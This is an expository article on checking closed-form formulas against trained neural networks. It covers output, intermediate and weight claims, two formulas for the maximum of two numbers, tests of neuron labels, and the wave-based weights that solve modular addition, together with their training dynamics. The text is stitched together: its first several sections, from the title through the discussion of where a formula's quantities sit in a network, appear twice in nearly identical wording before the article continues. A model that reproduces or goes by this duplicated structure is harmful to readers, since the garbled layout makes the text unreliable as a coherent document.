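# Checking closed-form explanations of neural networks against the networks themselves

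## What a formula for a neural network claims

A closed-form model of a neural network is an explicit formula, or a set of hand-chosen weights, that a researcher offers as a description of what a trained network computes. Such models belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks arrive at their outputs. A training procedure sets a network's weights automatically, and the people who ran the procedure usually cannot say what method the network uses. With a closed-form model, a researcher tries to write that method in algebra. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what the researcher means the formula to match.

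### A small network, step by step

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to determine which is larger. It has two hidden units between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one unit has the weights 1 and −1, the other has −1 and 1, and both biases are 0, then for a = 5 and b = 3 the units compute ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. These two results are the hidden activations for this input. Activations change from input to input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

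A final set of weights turns the hidden activations into logits, one score for each possible answer. The simplest choice here is to use the activations themselves as the logits, so "a is larger" scores 2 and "b is larger" scores 0. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. Bigger networks have several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples, combines its errors into a single number called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss, ∇L for the rate at which the loss changes with each of them, and η for the step size. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that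 an experimenter can record every weight and activation, and that networks are hard to understand because a great many numbers interact in nonlinear ways. That is a good reason to begin with tiny networks, though even these can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases), which it offers as challenging test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely.

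### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a fixed list for the token at that position. Each layer then adds to these numbers twice.

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query q from the receiving position and a key k from each position that might supply information. It scores each pair by q·k/√d, where d is the length of the lists q and k, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then adds a weighted mix of information from the supplying positions to the receiving one. Several heads work in parallel. The second addition comes from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which has the same form as the small network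 above. It applies a table of weights, a ReLU or a similar function, and another table of weights to each position separately.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum. After ℓ layers,

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the starting list and the other terms are what each layer's attention and MLP have added. A final table of weights converts the last h into one logit per token in the vocabulary. The sum is convenient, since a researcher can split a logit into the contributions of separate components. It is also slightly idealised: real transformers rescale the stream along the way, and the formula leaves that step out.

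### Three claims about one formula

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a network's mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes and how it combines them, as distinct from its input-output behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide this work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. They add that researchers have too often mistaken descriptions for conclusions. A closed-form model is such a description, and it can be used to make three claims of quite different strength.

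The output claim is that the formula and the network give the same answers. The intermediate claim is that the network also computes the quantities that appear in the formula and combines them as the formula does. The weight claim is that the network's trained weights are the ones the formula prescribes. The weight claim implies the other two, because the weights and the input together determine every activation and output. The other two do not imply the weight claim. For example, if one of a network's inputs is zero in every example, the weight on that input can take any value without changing any activation or output.

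In practice, no trained network matches a simple formula exactly. If a formula gives a weight of 1 and the trained weight is 0.98, the formula fails to reproduce a difference of 0.02. This difference is called the remainder, and a researcher has to report its size in the weights, activations or outputs.

### Two formulas for the larger of two numbers

Why not be content with the output claim? The maximum of two numbers shows the problem in a case that a reader can work through by hand. One formula, which Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, takes as a starting point, is

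max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

It starts from b and, if a is bigger, tops b up by the difference. Call it the top-up formula. The same paper uses two facts about absolute values, |a − b| = 2max(a, b) − a − b and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and putting these together gives

max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½(ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)).

This one starts from the midpoint of the two numbers and adds half the gap between them. Call it the midpoint formula. Here are both at a = 5, b = 3:

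| Quantity | Top-up formula | Midpoint formula |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | b = 3 | ½(a + b) = 4 |
| ReLU(a − b) | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(b − a) | absent | 0 |
| Amount added to the start | 2 | 1 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Output if ReLU(a − b) is forced to 0 | 3 | 4 |

The midpoint and top-up formulas both give 5 because they agree on every possible input. ReLU(b − a) always equals ReLU(a − b) − (a − b), and substituting this into the midpoint formula turns it into the top-up formula. Comparing more outputs therefore would not help to tell which formula a given network carries out.

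The two formulas compute different intermediate values. Swapping the inputs to a = 3, b = 5 changes the top-up formula's starting value from 3 to 5, while the midpoint formula's stays at 4. The last row of the table shows that their outputs no longer agree after an intervention on the one quantity they share. Both formulas can also be written as ReLU networks. Because b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), the top-up formula needs three hidden units, with activations 2, 3 and 0 at the input (5, 3). The midpoint formula needs four, ReLU(a + b), ReLU(−a − b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), with activations 8, 0, 2 and 0 at the same input.

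The maximum of a longer list of numbers can also be written with more than one exact formula. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, found formulas for the maximum of five, six, seven and eight numbers. These differ from the formulas that Rueß and colleagues had found independently for the same functions. Myrisiotis gives another formula for six numbers, which fits in a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units.

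Training need not settle on a single method, even in networks that people designed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations forward, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, by swapping in activations from a different input (patching) and checking whether the output matched that input's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The paper also constructs a pair of noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can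 show which network is which, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

### What counts as the same weights, or the same quantities

The weight claim should be tested only up to reordering and rescaling of the hidden units, because networks that differ only in these ways compute the same function. In the top-up network, for example, doubling the incoming weights of the unit ReLU(a − b) and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. At (5, 3), the unit's activation rises from 2 to 4, but it still contributes 2 to the answer. The same holds for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this property to remove the scaling ambiguity before comparing networks. An activation of 4 where the formula has 2 therefore does not count against the formula if the factor of two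 is constant and the next layer undoes it.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, reports a proof that two-layer ReLU networks have no other freedom in their weights, provided no two units switch on and off along the same boundary. The maximum networks don't meet this condition, because ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) both switch where a = b, and ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) both switch where b = 0. Two sets of weights could therefore compute the same maximum even though no rescaling turns one into the other. Deeper ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries.

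To make the intermediate claim, a researcher has to specify where in the network each quantity in the formula is located, and with enough freedom to choose the locations, may find almost anything. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched every subset of the units for places where each of two candidate algorithms might be implemented. Each algorithm fitted perfectly in several places, even under a test that intervened on the activations. Barez and colleagues mention a more extreme result by Sutter and colleagues, that even a network with random weights can appear to carry out the chosen algorithm if the translation between algorithm and activations may be arbitrarily complicated. I think closed-form models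 have an advantage here because deriving the formula from the weights identifies in advance which units hold which quantity, but this helps only if the researcher then keeps to that assignment.

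## What a formula for a neural network claims

A closed-form model of a neural network is an explicit formula, or a set of hand-chosen weights, that a researcher offers as a description of what a trained network computes. Such models are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network arrives at its outputs as well as which outputs it gives. A training procedure sets a network's weights automatically, and the people who ran the procedure usually cannot say what method the resulting network uses. A closed-form model is an attempt to write that method in algebra. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what the researcher means the formula to match.

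### A small network, step by step

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and determines which is larger. It has two hidden units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One unit has the weights 1 and −1, the other has −1 and 1, and both biases are 0. For a = 5 and b = 3, the units compute ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. These results are the hidden activations for this input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends, activations change with the input.

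A final set of weights turns the hidden activations into logits, one score for each possible answer. The simplest choice here is to use the activations themselves as the logits, so "a is larger" scores 2 and "b is larger" scores 0. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. Bigger networks have several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples, sums up its errors in a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss, ∇L for the rate at which the loss changes with each weight and bias, and η for the step size. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an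 experimenter can record every weight and activation, but that networks are hard to understand because a great many numbers interact in nonlinear ways. That is a good reason to begin with tiny networks, though even these can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases). ARC offers them as challenging test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely.

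### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a fixed list for the token at that position. Each layer then adds to these numbers twice, once through attention and once through an MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query q from the receiving position and a key k from each position that might supply information. It scores each pair by q·k/√d, where d is the length of q and of k, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then adds a weighted mix of information from the supplying positions to the receiving one. Several heads work in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) has the same structure as the small network above. It applies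 a table of weights, a ReLU or a similar function, and another table of weights to each position separately.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum. After ℓ layers,

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the starting list and the other terms are what each layer's attention and MLP have added. A final table of weights converts the last h into one logit per token in the vocabulary. The sum is convenient, since a researcher can split a logit into the contributions of separate components. It is also slightly idealised: real transformers rescale the stream along the way, and the formula leaves that step out.

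### Three claims about one formula

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a network's mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes and how it combines them, as distinct from its input-output behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. According to the paper, researchers have often mistaken the description for a conclusion. A closed-form model is one such description, and it can be used to make three claims of quite different strength.

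The output claim is that the formula and the network give the same answers. The intermediate claim is that the network also computes the quantities that appear in the formula and combines them as the formula does. The weight claim is that the network's trained weights are the ones the formula prescribes. The weight claim implies the other two, because the weights and the input together determine every activation and output. But the other two can hold without it. If one of the network's inputs is zero in every example, the weight on that input can take any value without changing any activation or output.

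A trained network rarely matches a simple formula exactly. For example, the formula may give a weight as 1 when the trained value is 0.98. The part that the formula fails to reproduce is the remainder, and a researcher has to report how large it is in the weights, activations or outputs.

### Two formulas for the larger of two numbers

Why not be content with the output claim? The maximum of two numbers shows the problem in a case that a reader can work through by hand. One formula, which Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, takes as a starting point, is

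max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

It starts from b and, if a is bigger, tops b up by the difference. Call it the top-up formula. The same paper uses two facts about absolute values, |a − b| = 2max(a, b) − a − b and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and putting these together gives

max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½(ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)).

This one starts from the midpoint of the two numbers and adds half the gap between them. Call it the midpoint formula. Here are both at a = 5, b = 3:

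| Quantity | Top-up formula | Midpoint formula |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | b = 3 | ½(a + b) = 4 |
| ReLU(a − b) | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(b − a) | absent | 0 |
| Amount added to the start | 2 | 1 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Output after setting ReLU(a − b) to 0 | 3 | 4 |

The two formulas agree at 5 because they are equal for every input. ReLU(b − a) always equals ReLU(a − b) − (a − b), and substituting this into the midpoint formula gives the top-up formula. Comparing more outputs therefore cannot show which of the two a given network carries out.

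The two formulas compute different intermediate values. Swapping the inputs to a = 3, b = 5 changes the top-up formula's starting value from 3 to 5, while the midpoint formula's stays at 4. The last row of the table shows that interfering with a quantity they share makes their outputs differ. Both formulas can also be written as ReLU networks. Because b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), the top-up formula fits in three hidden units, ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b), with activations 2, 3 and 0 at the input (5, 3). The midpoint formula fits in four, ReLU(a + b), ReLU(−a − b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), with activations 8, 0, 2 and 0 at the same input.

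The maximum of a longer list of numbers also has more than one exact formula. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) gives exact formulas for the maximum of five, six, seven and eight numbers. These differ from the formulas that Rueß and colleagues had found independently for the same functions. Myrisiotis adds another formula for six numbers, which fits in a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units.

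Trained networks, like these designed ones, can produce the same behavior by different methods. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations forward, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in each network. They replaced the units' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match that input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The paper also constructs a pair of noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Setting the input and measuring the output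 at that delay therefore cannot tell them apart, even over many trials. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

### What counts as the same weights, or the same quantities

The weight claim should be tested only up to reordering and rescaling of the hidden units, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. In the top-up network, doubling the incoming weights of the unit ReLU(a − b) and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. At (5, 3), the unit's activation rises from 2 to 4, but its contribution to the answer is still 2. The same holds for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Listing the hidden units in another order also leaves the output unchanged. An activation of 4 where the formula has 2 is therefore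 not a failure if the factor of two is constant and the next layer undoes it.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, reports a proof that two-layer ReLU networks have no other freedom in their weights if no two units switch on and off along the same boundary. The maximum networks do not meet this condition, because ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) both switch where a = b, and ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) both switch where b = 0. The proof therefore does not rule out two sets of weights that compute the same function but cannot be rescaled into each other. Deeper ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries.

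The intermediate claim has to specify where in the network each quantity of the formula sits, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose the place may find almost anything. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They took two candidate algorithms and searched every subset of the units for places where each might be implemented. Each algorithm fitted perfectly in several places, even under a test that intervened on the activations. Barez and colleagues mention a more extreme result by Sutter and colleagues, that even a network with random weights can appear to carry out the algorithm of interest if the translation between algorithm and activations may be as complicated as one likes. Closed-form models have some protection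 against this because a derivation from the weights fixes in advance which units hold which quantity, but only as long as the researcher sticks to the derivation.

### Why a formula can fail where a label often cannot

A formula for a hidden unit gives a specific activation for each input. If a unit computes ReLU(a − b), its activation is 2 at (a, b) = (5, 3), 0 at (3, 5) and 4 at (7, 3), so a measured value of 3 at (7, 3) would contradict the formula. The verbal label "this unit responds when a is larger" is less precise, because activations of 3, 4 and 40 at (7, 3) would all fit it.

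Labels of that sort are common, and so are lenient ways of checking them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only for pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A popular check is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because every pet is an animal and the check leaves out the animals that don't activate the neuron. A stricter measure, which also counts the pictures where the label applies and the neuron is off, gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5. The researchers ran two sanity tests on 18 scoring methods, one that deleted half of the correct labels and one that added surplus ones, and only five methods passed both. Verbal labels can therefore be tested, but the scores from many of the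 usual methods barely change when the labels are wrong.

Even when an explanation is a formula, a researcher can loosen the tolerance afterwards until the formula passes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers should fix numerical thresholds before the analysis and count a claim that misses its threshold as failed, rather than replace it with a weaker one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for failure, and finds that many current interpretations lack them. Formulas make such criteria easy to write down, and sometimes a different formula turns out to fit better. Earlier work had described the input weights of networks that do modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) as smooth waves, but *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that square waves describe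 trained ReLU networks better.

The checks on a closed-form model build on one another. A researcher derives the formula from the task and the trained weights, replaces those weights with it, and measures what changes. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so the researcher then intervenes on the activations to see whether the network uses the quantities in the formula. A good enough formula may also support a mathematical proof about the network's performance. More than one formula can pass all these checks, and choosing between them takes further evidence. The checks themselves need testing on networks deliberately built with a known mechanism. The last step is to measure how much of the network the formula covers, which becomes more important in large language models.

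## Deriving a formula from the task and the weights

A researcher can work out weights that would solve a task, or look for a pattern in the weights of a network trained on it. Both approaches lead to the same solution for modular addition, the standard test case. The task is to compute n + m mod p, the remainder after dividing n + m by a fixed whole number p (12 on a clock face).

### Weights that solve modular addition

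*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights for this task. The network has one layer of N hidden units and no biases. It receives n as a list of p numbers with a 1 in position n and 0 everywhere else, and m in the same way. Each unit therefore adds one weight for n and one for m, then squares the sum instead of applying a ReLU. The final layer outputs p logits, one for each possible answer q.

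The weights of unit k are waves:

- weight for n: cos A, where A = 2πkn/p + φ₁
- weight for m: cos B, where B = 2πkm/p + φ₂
- weight from the unit to answer q: cos C, where C = 2πkq/p + φ₃

The frequency k is the number of complete waves that fit into the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways. Every unit has its own phases. In a network with more than p units, the frequencies repeat with new phases.

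Squaring the sum of the two input weights gives the unit's activation:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The unit's contribution to the logit for q is this activation times cos C. Since cos X · cos C = ½cos(X − C) + ½cos(X + C), the product splits into nine cosines. One of them is ½cos(A + B − C), which written out is

½cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

This is the useful one, because it depends on the inputs and the answer only through n + m − q. To make it line up across units, Gromov requires φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every unit. The phases then drop out of this term, but not out of the other eight:

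| Term | Phase that remains |
|---|---|
| ½cos(A + B − C) | none |
| cos C | φ₁ + φ₂ |
| ¼cos(2A − C) | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| ¼cos(2B − C) | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| ¼cos(2A + C) | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| ¼cos(2B + C) | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| ½cos(A + B + C) | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| ½cos(A − B − C) | −2φ₂ |
| ½cos(A − B + C) | 2φ₁ |

Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each unit, so the eight unwanted terms vary randomly from unit to unit and mostly cancel. Their total typically grows like √N, while the useful term adds up to N/2 at the right answer. With 100 units, the useful term totals 50 and the unwanted terms about 10. With 10,000 units, the totals are 5,000 and about 100.

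### The arithmetic for p = 5

If p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, the right answer is 7 mod 5 = 2. A single unit with k = 1 and all phases zero has input weights cos 216° = −0.81 and cos 288° = 0.31. They add up to −0.5, and squaring the sum gives an activation of 0.25. The output weights for q = 0 to 4 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so this unit raises the logit for 0 the most and lowers the logit for the right answer.

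Averaging over many units with frequency 1 and random phases leaves only the useful term, ½cos(2π(7 − q)/5). It equals 0.5 for q = 2, 0.15 for q = 1 and q = 3, and −0.40 for q = 0 and q = 4. The right answer now comes first, but its neighbours are fairly close behind. Adding the second frequency separates them. Leaving out the factor of ½:

| q | n + m − q | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
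| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Frequencies 3 and 4 repeat the columns for 2 and 1, and frequency 0 adds the same amount to every answer, so k = 1 and k = 2 are enough. For any odd p, the sum over k = 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 at the right answer and −½ everywhere else.

### Finite width, and the missing proof for ReLU

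The cancellation across frequencies in the last table is exact, but the cancellation across phases is only approximate because a finite number of random angles never cancels completely. Gromov's weights are therefore an approximate solution that improves with width.

Gromov also reported that the same weights work with ReLU in place of squaring, at a greater width, but could offer only experiments as evidence. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* supplied a proof in March 2026. The nine-term expansion no longer applies, so the proof averages over the phases directly. If A and B are spread evenly around the circle, the average of

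ReLU(cos A + cos B) · cos(A + B + Δ), with Δ = 2πk(q − n − m)/p,

works out to (4/3π²)cos Δ. At the right answer Δ is a whole number of turns, so every unit adds about 0.135 on average. At a wrong answer the cosines cancel across frequencies, just as they do for p = 5. By the law of large numbers, the right logit then pulls ahead of the others as N grows, with probability one.

The proof also helps to explain why ReLU needs more width. For one ReLU unit, the average contribution to the right answer is 0.28 times the standard deviation of that contribution. The same calculation for a squared unit gives 0.49. Summing over N units improves either ratio by √N, so a ReLU network should need about (0.49/0.28)² ≈ 3 times as many units. The accuracies in the paper, for p = 97 and averaged over 40 random draws of the phases, fit this well:

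| Squared units | Accuracy | ReLU units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 96 | 58.5% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 192 | 92.2% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 384 | 99.87% |

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves the ReLU result again with an explicit error bound. For a given pair of inputs, a network with N units gives a wrong answer with probability at most 2p·exp(−Ng²/72), where g = (4/3π²)(1 − cos(2π/p)). For p = 97, the bound falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only at about 4.7 billion units, whereas 256 units already reach 97.9% accuracy in practice. One reason for the gap is that the bound has to hold for any choice of nonzero frequencies, even when every unit has the same one.

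*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* gives explicit weights for another two-layer ReLU network that performs the task. The 2025 paper likens this network's input weights to the "Pizza" algorithm, an alternative method for modular addition.

Gromov's derivation carries over to some other tasks. It still works if any functions of n and m replace them, so the same weights with n² and m² in the waves compute n² + m² mod p. Gromov could train networks to multiply but had no formula for the weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found one by using logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. For p = 5, the successive powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the logarithms of 3 and 4 are 3 and 2. These add up to 5, which is 1 mod 4, and 2¹ = 2 is 3 × 4 mod 5. The waves now use the logarithms, with p − 1 in place of p, and zero needs separate treatment.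 The same paper gives weights for sums of more than two numbers, but the width they need grows exponentially with the number of terms.

### From trained weights to a formula

Suppose a researcher has only a trained unit's p weights for n, written w_0 to w_(p−1). The discrete Fourier transform shows whether they form a wave and, if so, which one. For each frequency k, it computes two sums over j:

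c_k = (2/p) Σ w_j cos(2πkj/p) and s_k = (2/p) Σ w_j sin(2πkj/p).

The strength of frequency k is √(c_k² + s_k²), and its phase is the angle whose cosine and sine are proportional to c_k and −s_k. For example, the five weights 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81 give c_1 = s_1 = 0, c_2 = 1 and s_2 = 0, so they form a wave with frequency 2, strength 1 and phase 0. In a trained network, the other frequencies have small strengths rather than exactly zero, and they belong to the remainder.

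Doing this for a unit's weights on n, on m and on the answers gives three frequencies and three phases. The unit fits the formula if the frequencies agree and the output phase φ₃ is the sum of the input phases φ₁ and φ₂. Gromov found that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around 0 in trained networks, and more tightly with the AdamW optimizer than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks also reached full accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did, because training can adjust phases that are random in the formula. So the formula describes the family that the trained weights belong to, but not their individual values.

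The phase rule has held up better than the exact shape of the waves. In the ReLU networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the input weights were closer to square waves, but the three frequencies agreed in every unit with clearly periodic weights, and the output phases had a correlation of 0.9986 with the sums of the input phases. In networks with tanh activations, the phases followed the rule only up to a shift of half a turn, which suggests a somewhat different algorithm.

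### The transformer case and the current account

The best-known early example of reading a formula off a trained network is a one-layer transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan, Lieberum, Smith and Steinhardt reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition. They found that the network represents each number as a point on a circle, (cos ωn, sin ωn), and combines the points with trigonometric identities such as

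cos(ω(n + m)) = cos ωn · cos ωm − sin ωn · sin ωm.

Adding two numbers thus becomes adding two rotations. The work was part of the study of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, and rather suddenly, gets unseen examples right. Knowing the formula let researchers track the waves during training, and the waves grew steadily well before the accuracy on unseen examples jumped.

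He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account for two-layer networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a ReLU network with 512 units on all 529 input pairs for p = 23. After training, each unit's weights were close to a single cosine. Together the units covered all 11 frequencies, with phases spread evenly around the circle and nearly equal amplitudes. Each unit in this network has the same weights for both inputs, so φ₁ = φ₂ and the phase rule becomes φ₃ = 2φ₁, which the measured phases matched.

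For the logits, He and colleagues switched from ReLU to squaring, which is easier to analyse. To justify this, they changed the activation function in the trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, the level expected from guessing, with x or x³. This is because ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x part cancels across units with evenly spread phases. This leaves ½|x|, which, like x², has the same value at x and −x.

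If the frequencies, phases and heights are perfectly balanced, the logit for q is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[q = n + m] + (p/4)·([q = 2n] + [q = 2m]),

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 otherwise. For p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, this gives 1.5 for the right answer 2, −1 for 0 and 4, and 0.25 for 1 and 3. The two smaller peaks come from 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8. They do no harm to the prediction, but Gromov's formula has no such peaks. The table of nine terms shows why. When φ₁ = φ₂, the phase φ₁ − φ₂ vanishes, so ¼cos(2A − C) and ¼cos(2B − C) no longer cancel across units. I find this a good advertisement for writing the logits out in full. Both formulas predict the right answer for every input, yet they disagree about particular wrong answers, and anyone with access to the logits can check which is right.

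The spread of frequencies and phases across the units also affects the loss. With 128 units and weights set by the formula, the average loss was 1.64 when the units shared a single frequency, 0.029 with four frequencies and about 10⁻¹⁴ with the full set. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82.

### Does training reach these weights?

Nothing so far shows that training must produce these weights. Gradient descent may never find a formula, even if that formula solves the task perfectly. In experiments, training often finds the waves, but whether it does depends on the settings. Gromov got them with plain gradient descent and no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks all weights during training). In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used a different loss and activation function and replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, their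 network memorised its training set and scored 0% on unseen pairs. A small amount of weight decay raised that score to almost 100%, but too much stopped the network from learning at all.

For a theorem, one has to simplify. He and colleagues analyse training with infinitely small steps, squared activations, the full addition table and very small starting weights. Under these conditions the units hardly affect one another early in training, and neither do the frequencies within a unit. For one frequency in one unit, let α be the strength of the input wave, β the strength of the output wave and D = 2φ₁ − φ₃ the amount by which the phases miss the rule. Then, approximately,

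- α grows at the rate 2pαβ cos D
- β grows at the rate pα² cos D
- D changes at the rate −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

If α and β start out equal, the bracket in the last line is 3β, which is positive, so D moves towards 0. As it does, cos D approaches 1 and both waves grow faster. Larger waves also make D approach 0 faster. A frequency with a small initial advantage can therefore grow much stronger than the others.

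The paper derives three results from this, all for squared activations. If each unit starts with a single frequency, the other frequencies remain negligible throughout an initial stage of training. If the approximation errors are dropped from the equations, D converges to 0. And if a unit starts with many frequencies of equal strength, the one with the smallest initial D comes to dominate with high probability. For ReLU, the paper shows only that a gradient step on weights that are already a single wave mostly reinforces that wave. The step also adds multiples of the wave's frequency, with a strength that falls off as 1/r² for the r-th multiple. This is reasonable evidence that the waves are stable under ReLU, but it doesn't show that training reaches them from a random start. Squared activations are also a poor choice in practice, since a few well-aligned units tend to outgrow all the others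 and training becomes unstable.

He et al. assume that waves are the right way to decompose the weights, whereas Wang et al. derive the waves from the training data. If the first number is fixed at n, each second number m has the label m + n, so the data amount to a shift by n. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, and waves are the patterns that all these shifts have in common. When the weights are small, the leading terms of the gradient therefore split into separate equations for each frequency. Weight decay acts as a threshold, because a frequency that grows too slowly shrinks away before it can become large.

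This derivation assumes an activation function that is smooth and has some curvature near zero, which rules out ReLU. The simplified equations were tested against a real network with p = 7 and 50 units, with both starting from the same weights. About half of the units developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. For bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the method predicts that the shared patterns are the Hadamard functions, which take only two values, and the trained networks developed weights of that kind.

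### From clocks to groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a way of combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing and an inverse for every element. The rotations and reflections of a triangle also form a group, in which the order of combination matters. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to all finite groups.

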